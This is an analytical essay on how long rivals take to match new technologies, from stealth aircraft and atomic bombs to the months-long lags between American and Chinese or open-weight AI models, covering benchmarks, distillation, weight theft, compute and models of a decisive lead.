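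The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in more than complexity. Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while China was still learning to assemble Russian fighters in the 1990s.

Robert Farley, another political scientist, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship first but built theirs more slowly. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern comparison, which China seems to have mastered better than stealth.

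In a reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis pointed out that the science of stealth had been public since 1962 and that American engineering professors had published on it since the 1980s. Yet in 2019 they still saw no rival to the United States in stealth. Secret science is therefore unlikely to explain the lag. China's success with guided weapons suggests that some kinds of weapon have become much harder to copy than others.

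Mauro Gilli said that some skills take decades to acquire, however much a government wants them. He was answering the objection the Gillis heard most often from political scientists, that a country could copy a weapon if it wanted to badly enough. He said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Chinese engines have since replaced Russian ones in much of the fleet. This fits his claim that catching up takes a long time, but it also shows how quickly evidence of a lag can go out of date. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, makes the very broad claim that China has caught up with the West in technology or overtaken it.

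### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also replied to the Gillis' article, and the journal printed their reply with the brothers' answer in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz already had a theory of how military innovations spread, which puts less weight on how hard a weapon is to make and more on what a country must change to use it.

Horowitz's (2010) *adoption capacity theory*, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a new technology, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and armed forces able to change how they recruit, train or operate. A high price can prevent poor states from adopting a technology. The need for a major reorganisation can also prevent a rich state from adopting it if its armed forces resist change.

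States that cannot or will not adopt an innovation can instead counter it, form an alliance or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation. The Soviet Union countered stealth with better air defences, and German engineers had an airborne detector for British microwave radar in use within months. A long lag may therefore mean that the rival chose another response, not that it tried to copy the technology and failed.

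The theory fits Britain's greater gain from radar in 1940. It is less useful for explaining test-to-test lags, because a country can explode a bomb or fly a prototype without reorganising its forces.

Organisational capacity is also hard to measure. In an earlier dispute about the spread of suicide bombing, Gilli and Gilli (2015) criticised how Horowitz measured it, in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. An analyst who judges an army's flexibility after seeing whether it adopted a weapon can make almost any case fit the theory.

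### How quickly companies copy products

Studies of companies have much larger samples. In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared what it took to develop 48 new products with what it took to imitate them legally. The products came from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the economists used the innovating firms' estimates.

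Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost on average about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent as long as innovation or longer than innovation. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

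Mansfield counted imitation time from the start of the rival's research to the day the rival's product went on sale, so it is close to effort time. If a leader took five years to develop a product and a rival started work when that product went on sale, the average ratio would give a lag of three and a half years.

The government programmes vary just as widely. Soviet engineers took about 40 percent as long to copy the V-2 as Germany had taken to develop it. The first Soviet atomic bomb took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Counting both efforts from the decisions of early 1950, the Soviet hydrogen bomb took about twice as long as the American one, although the Americans had been studying the problem since the war.

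Patents gave innovators only limited protection. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent. The rival's own research also seems to matter. Mansfield notes that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner, even if they did not invent them.

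Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long 46 major product innovations were on the market before competitors began to enter. The average time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

This seems to contradict the Gillis, but the two findings measure different things. Agarwal and Gort recorded the arrival of the first competitors from anywhere in an industry, while a military lag usually concerns one particular country. More potential entrants can shorten the wait even if none of them works any faster. If rivals work independently and each is equally likely to succeed in any year:

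average wait for the first entrant = average time for one rival ÷ number of rivals

If each rival would take 30 years on average, one rival enters after 30 years, but the first of ten enters after three.

Companies can also buy machines, hire a competitor's staff and license patents, while governments block military rivals from doing the same. A company can then enter a market with a cheaper or inferior product. The Gillis, by contrast, ask how long a country takes to match the performance of the best weapons.

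Complex civilian products can also take rivals a long time to match. China still has no certified airliner engine of its own, and no other company has an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in commercial use that matches ASML's. Typical products may have become easier to copy while the most complex ones, civilian or military, have become harder.

### Scoring the cases

The table sorts ten pairings from the eight cases by test-to-test lag. Jet engines and chips each appear twice because their early and recent lags differ so much. S marks a feature that should have shortened the lag, L marks one that should have lengthened it, and a dash marks mixed evidence.

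| Technology and rival | Lag | Idea or plant | Complexity | Cost | Demonstration | Specimen | Moving target | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, Britain | 8 months | S | S | S | S | – | L | S |
| ICBM, United States | 1 year 3 months | L | L | S | – | L | L | S |
| Derwent jet engine, Soviet Union | 2 years 7 months | L | S | S | S | S | L | S |
| Hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | 3 years | S | S | – | – | L | – | S |
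| Microwave radar, Germany | 3 years 1 month | – | S | – | – | S | L | L |
| SN51 chip, Soviet Union | about 4 years | L | L | – | S | – | L | S |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | 4 years 1 month | L | L | L | S | L | – | S |
| EUV machine, China | 24 years | L | L | – | S | – | S | L |
| Stealth-fighter engine, China | about 25 years | L | L | – | S | L | S | – |
| Stealth aircraft, Russia | 32 years 1 month | – | L | L | S | – | S | L |

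The rival's desire for the technology fits the length of the lag best. In all six pairings where the rival pushed hard, it caught up within little more than four years. Complexity fits second best, since rivals matched all four of the simpler technologies within about three years.

The American ICBM is the clearest exception to the pattern that complex technologies take longer to match. It was a large, difficult project, but the lag was short because the Americans had begun in earnest before the Soviet Union succeeded. The Soviet atomic bomb had most of the features that should lengthen a lag, but Stalin shortened it by giving the project everything it needed. Germany took a long time to match microwave radar, although the valve was easy to copy, because it had decided to shut its own laboratories.

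Short and long lags differ little in whether the technology had been demonstrated. The three longest lags involve technologies whose older versions stayed useful for many years, which seems to contradict the theory that lags are longer when a technology keeps changing. This is probably a selection effect, because rivals give up on old milestones when a technology changes quickly, and nobody records how long they would have taken to reach them.

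The effects of a technology's complexity and of how much rivals wanted it are hard to separate. Rivals took between one and about four years to match the three complex technologies they pursued urgently, and more than 20 years to match the three they began late or pursued without much urgency. But all three long lags began after 1975, so the Gillis could reasonably attribute them to growing complexity.

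Effort times help separate the two. Effort took about 3 to 4 years for the ICBM, the SN51 chip and the atomic bomb, and about 6 years for the EUV machine, 8 for the stealth aircraft and 25 for the stealth-fighter engine. This supports the Gillis' view that copying has become harder, but except for the engine, the increase is much smaller than the total lags suggest.

None of these patterns is strong evidence. Anyone scoring the cases already knows the lags, and the Soviet Union or Russia is the rival in half of them. Chance could also easily produce a good fit. If a feature had nothing to do with lags and applied to three of the ten pairings at random, those three would include at least two of the three longest lags 18 percent of the time. With seven unrelated features, this would happen for at least one about 76 percent of the time.

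## Measured lags between AI developers

AI developers usually match one another's test scores within months. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. These lags are easier to measure than those for jet engines or stealth aircraft, because companies announce their models and outsiders can give them all the same tests. But the lags are measured from a model's release, which may come long after the company first had it working, so they are closer to service-to-service lags than to test-to-test ones.

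### From o1-preview to R1

To measure an AI lag, analysts choose a milestone score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. They then compare the release dates of the first model on each side to reach that score.

On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months and eight days later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable reasoning model that anyone could download, but says it did not fully catch up.

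DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, dated 17 December 2024. It reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on an American mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2 percent. The earlier o1-preview had scored only about 45 percent. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. R1 therefore matched the December o1 in mathematics within five weeks, but did not match it in science. The four months between o1-preview and R1 are a better measure of how long DeepSeek took to release a model of the same kind.

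### Open-weight and closed models

R1 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The leading American companies keep their best models *closed*, so customers can use them but not copy them.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

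Epoch calculates a lag for every day in the period. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test is lenient, and it gets easier to pass as the scores become less certain. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

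The index scores suggest that even six months may be too short. Open-weight models were on average eight points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Another difficulty is that scores jump with each new model, so a rival's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November. Kimi's lag was eight and a half months counted from GPT-5's release, or five months counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores gives a lag of about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

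The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the lead on Epoch's index changed at least four times, going from OpenAI to Google and back twice. Google took a little over three months to beat GPT-5, but OpenAI took only 23 days to beat Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these changes may not be real, since GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points and each score had a margin of error of about five points either way.

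### American and Chinese models

In a separate analysis covering 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to top its index was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Epoch's average lag was seven months for Chinese models and three for open-weight ones over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is probably due to the method, because in the comparison between countries Epoch counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

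The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models like students taking an exam, and estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

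DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI had reason to favour American models and DeepSeek had reason to favour its own, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, on all three mathematics tests, but was 16 or 17 points behind it on the two non-public tests.

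This pattern would appear if DeepSeek had trained its model for well-known benchmarks. However, the non-public tests also covered different skills, such as rewriting a program in another language. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's public hacking test, so familiarity with the questions cannot be the whole explanation.

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model roughly matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's non-public programming test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the earlier Opus 4.6.

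### The British tests of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro that July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that both models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter lags came from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did as well as one released five months before. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse.

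Small differences in reliability compound over a long task, as they do in a chip factory. A model that completes each of 32 independent steps 98 percent of the time would complete the whole attack 52 percent of the time, while one that completes each step 95 percent of the time would succeed only 19 percent of the time. The institute could not tell whether the Chinese models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they could not sustain a long plan.

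AISI warned that its results cover only hacking ability. They also do not show whether open-weight models will soon match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded.

Later figures show longer lags. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind at hacking. On a test using photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

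| Source | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American, 2023 to 2025 | General index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
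| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Whether the gap is closing

In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The evidence since then is mixed, partly because a rival looks closest just after it releases a model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch's daily averages avoid this problem of release timing.

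A short lag can also go with a wide gap in scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on the same index, GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic model. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a difference of 28 percent. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score is rising. When the best models get most questions right, a gap of two points may take a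 long time to close.

The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. It gave no method for that figure, and a recent change to Artificial Analysis's tests had slightly lowered Chinese scores. But a growing lag is consistent with Epoch's autumn figures.

### Models that the public cannot use

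Epoch gives an index score only to models with enough public test results, and it notes that companies do not always release their most capable ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Counting only publicly released models would hide almost half the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on this test.

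It would also shorten the measured lag, because counting would start only when a company put an equally capable model on sale. The months in which only Anthropic and its chosen partners had one would not count. GPT-5.5 did, however, beat Mythos Preview on another of CAISI's hacking tests.

For OpenAI's o3, the measured lag differs by four months depending on whether it is counted from the model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In Epoch's later table, the first Chinese model to score higher is Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. That is 13 months after the announcement and nine after the release, although OpenAI may have changed o3 between those two dates.

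### Matching a score with a smaller model

A developer can match a rival's score using less *compute*, or computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train its model. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but a small error would not explain such a large difference. Developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, so Moonshot's result does not show that it could have carried out a training run as large as xAI's.

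Followers' models may also be cheaper to use. Epoch's newsletter described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. An attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether people can rely on a model at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's models so profitable. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but there is other evidence that the newer models can do difficult practical work. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

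### Published methods, open weights and people

OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, which learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. Other developers could then use the method, and they could also start from R1's weights instead of training a model from scratch. Open weights are less useful to the company with the best open-weight model, because the models it is trying to match are closed.

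Staff moves are harder to assess because public records rarely show what a new employee contributed. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, attributes China's progress to its growing expertise and its researchers' skill at adapting models to the chips they can get. This would count as independent work, but he does not separate it from what those researchers learned elsewhere.

Access to hardware also affects the lag. Chinese developers have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer.

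### What is known about distillation

The most disputed channel is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model can learn some of the stronger model's skills without the developer seeing the stronger model's weights.

The technique clearly works. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train six smaller models and released them alongside R1. The dispute is about whether Chinese developers did the same with American models against the owners' wishes, and how much they gained.

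OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later told the peer reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which could have included text written by other AI systems.

Anthropic has made broader accusations, alleging that Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories ran "industrial-scale" campaigns and used millions of exchanges with American models as training data, according to Axios. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports.

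Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models, so it is well placed to notice someone collecting answers on a large scale, though it also has a commercial interest in making the accusation. It cannot see how a rival used the answers or how good the rival's model would have been without them. The agencies' statement officially supports the claim that collection took place, but it is still an accusation by one side and does not estimate how many months distillation saved.

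Blocking distillation partially tests how much rivals depended on it, because those that did should fall behind. In October 2026 Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences against distillation, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with such measures. But the US government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that autumn, and Z.ai reportedly delayed new models because it had less computing power. If the Chinese lag does grow to nine months, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing access to American models from the effect of losing access to chips.

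## Which features carry over to AI

AI has most of the features that went with short lags in the earlier cases. The main exception is its dependence on chips and data centres, which take years to build. AI models can also spread in two ways that had no close equivalent in those cases. Someone who steals a model can run it without building a factory, and a company can train its own model on the answers a rival's model gives.

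### Compute, fissile material and chip plants

A developer that knows how to train a model still needs enough compute to do it, much as a country with a bomb design still needs plutonium. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as inputs that a country can build up or try to deny to an adversary. Some of these are slow to expand. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 15 months to 5.5 years.

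But plutonium was never for sale, whereas Chinese developers have bought chips and rented them abroad. The compute needed to reach a given score also falls as methods improve. Sytsma cites an estimate that recent software progress has had the same effect as doubling a developer's compute every six months. If that pace held and a rival learned the same methods:

wait = 6 months × log₂(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)

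A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute could match a given model 12 months later, and one with a tenth could match it after about 20 months. Bomb designers could not have cut the plutonium they needed to a quarter by waiting a year. By the time an AI rival matched the model, the leader would have used the same methods on more chips to build a better one.

Chip plants are a closer comparison because AI depends on them directly. China took three to five years to match TSMC's 7-nanometre chips, mostly with imported machines, and it has not matched ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A country cut off from foreign chips would face lags like these, though it could partly make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it had enough electricity.

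### Training methods and the two-stage bomb

A new training method is more like the two-stage principle of the hydrogen bomb, because a capable team that has the idea can often carry it out with equipment it already owns. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek released a model of the same kind about four months after o1.

Rivals can rediscover a secret method even if nobody leaks it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from secrets about the physical world, which anyone clever enough can rediscover. For example, Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept its discovery secret, but other researchers published the same idea years later.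 The paper adds that a good enough AI might also rediscover such secrets, which could help a follower as much as a leader.

The comparison is also weaker because a country needed the two-stage idea to build a two-stage hydrogen bomb, whereas an AI developer that misses one improvement usually ends up with a somewhat worse model. AI lags should therefore vary less than hydrogen bomb lags did. Testing new ideas also takes compute, so a rival with few chips can test fewer ideas.

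### Engineering skill and turbine blades

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, notes that training a leading model takes months of engineering work and carefully chosen data. The knowledge of how to do this is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes it much harder to contain than a model's weights, according to a RAND report on keeping it secret.

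Knowledge of how to make turbine blades is just as scattered, and China still took decades to acquire it. AI skills should spread faster, because software can be copied exactly, while a foundry has to cast every blade correctly. AI engineers can also find out within months whether a training run has worked, whereas some engine faults appear only after thousands of hours of use. AI would be more like turbines if engineers could learn the important skills only on enormous clusters of chips that few companies owned. Engineers elsewhere might then be able to read about the methods but not practise them.

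### Cost, visibility, pace and desire

A closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many governments and large companies could afford that, but staying near the front costs far more in total. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They add that the largest American cloud companies were spending several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. If the next important advance needs much more than this, only the United States and perhaps China could reach it. Judging by cost, the lag is therefore likely to be short between the richest competitors and long for everyone else.

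Companies normally demonstrate a new ability by selling it, so rivals soon know that it is possible. Rivals would have less to go on if a developer kept its best model for its own use. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders would see little. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told them that whoever quietly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world".

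The target also moves quickly, so a follower can match each milestone within a fairly short time and still never catch up, as with Soviet chips. But AI clearly resembles the short-lag cases in how badly rivals want the technology, which was the feature that fitted those cases best. American and Chinese developers are already spending heavily, so almost none of the lag comes from a late decision to start.

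### Stolen weights

Soviet spies brought home a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors. An AI model's weights are the finished product, so a thief with suitable chips can run the model at once. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Running a model of that generation usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that rate, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4.

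*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is plausible for a country far behind, but the leading Chinese developers are only months behind on public models, so theft could save them years only if the stolen model were well ahead of the public ones.

Nobody has measured how much time such a theft saves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though some thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. *CloakLM* adds that models are harder to protect once customers are using them, because developers run the same weights on rented machines in many places. Strict secrecy may not be enough. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being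 Stolen?* recounts that Los Alamos kept its working groups apart and monitored their communications, yet historians have identified four Soviet spies there.

Stealing a model does not teach a rival how to train the next one. A rival that relied on theft alone would always have to wait for the leader to finish each model, as Soviet engineers waited for new American chips to copy. Running a stolen model for a whole economy would also take a great many chips. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. Stolen weights could close a gap in what two countries' best models can do within days, but still leave a large gap in how much each country can use them.

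### Training on a product that is for sale

Distillation, which uses one model's answers to help train a competitor, has even less of a precedent. Soviet engineers could learn what to make by studying the Rolls-Royce engines, but they could not use those engines to cast blades for their own.

An AI company can cut off a customer, unlike a country that has already exported an engine. It can also keep its best model off the market, although it then loses the revenue. Governments can restrict sales too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive to an AI company, ostensibly over the cybersecurity risks of making a frontier model generally available. Distillation can therefore shorten lags only while leaders keep selling access to models worth copying.

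### Kokotajlo's model and his correction

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part. He modelled research as a stock of ideas, some public and some private. Every project can use the public ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most ideas available to it, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total.

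Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled plans and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better because one organisation leaks less than a whole economy, and the project would need secrecy for only a few years. Investors or a government could support it for about five years while it kept its discoveries to itself.

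A few months later he realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related as follows:

lead in years = unshared ideas ÷ ideas rivals find per year

If rivals find 10 ideas a year, a project with 30 unshared ideas has a three-year lead. If they find 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

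Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Research works like this if every project keeps all its ideas private. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

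Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that if progress became ten times faster, the lead needed for a decisive advantage would shrink from 30 years to three. But if the field produces 10 ideas a year at the slower speed and 100 at the faster one, both leads amount to 300 ideas. A project with 30 unshared ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either speed, so faster research does not bring it any closer. Kokotajlo still thought a company might succeed if it did about 30 percent of the strategically important research itself.

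A reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as research does. Suppose private ideas leak after a year regardless of the pace of research. A project that finds 10 private ideas a year holds about 10 that nobody else has, and one that finds 100 a year holds about 100. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but didn't know whether it would offset his correction. The argument depends on rivals not rediscovering the ideas sooner and on AI not making spying easier. Kokotajlo had written in his original essay that AI might make spying either easier or harder.

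### Why expectations differ

People who expect AI leads to stay short point to the many ways to catch up. Engineers change jobs, several teams can find the same method, and some developers release their model weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* mentions the view that nothing fundamental prevents one laboratory from overtaking another. Open-weight models may also make a lead harder to fund. An opinion piece in Palladium estimates that research and training can account for over half of a major laboratory's compute costs. A company that sells access to an open-weight model avoids those costs and can undercut the laboratories that pay them.

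Those who expect leads in AI to last emphasise advantages that rivals cannot download. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes the American advantage in computing infrastructure as decisive. Leading companies that keep their best models closed can also use them to speed up their own research while rivals work with weaker models. Pruet and colleagues note that abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first developer to pass one important threshold may be the first to pass many.

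Pruet and colleagues also distinguish gradual improvement from sudden jumps. If AI improves smoothly as compute grows, a country slightly behind will have slightly worse AI. If it improves in jumps, even a small lead could give one country a capability its rivals lack for a while. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, a Modern War Institute article on nuclear deterrence, considers the extreme case, in which the first superintelligence can disable an enemy's command systems. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, but the historical lags are not evidence of whether such a system is possible.

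### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma tried to work out when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do any human work, would shrink and when it would grow. He defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He measures national income, not military power.

His model has a leading bloc and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the technology. Higher income pays for more hardware, which limits how much AI each bloc can use. After the leader's initial advantage has faded, the equation for technology is:

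yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × gap in AI use

If *a* is negative, the follower tends to catch up as knowledge spreads. If *a* is positive, AI speeds up the leader's own research by more than the spread of knowledge helps the follower. The leader also learns from using AI more widely, which *b* measures, so the gap can grow even when *a* is negative if *b* is large enough.

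Sytsma simulated 20 years under each of 4,000 combinations of assumptions, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

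The conditions favoured convergence in 20 to 24 percent of runs. In the rest, they favoured a growing gap that did not reach 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A head start eight times as long raised the share of extreme outcomes by about half when investment was slow and by less than half when it was fast.

Whether AI accelerated its own development mattered more. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive *a*. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and two did so through learning from use alone. Sytsma's newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years when AI accelerated its own development and about 14.5 years when it did not.

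He also simulated a follower that tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps that would otherwise have occurred in runs where AI did not accelerate its own development, but only 12 percent in runs where it did.

Sytsma chose wide ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely, so the percentages are not probabilities. He drew *a* from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of his draws were positive, and in his model any positive value makes the gap grow. Much of the divergence therefore follows from the range he chose.

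The upper limit of 0.50 depends on how well a leader can keep its discoveries private. Sytsma assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain from automating AI research after ideas had spread. If it kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.21, and about 41 percent of draws would be positive.

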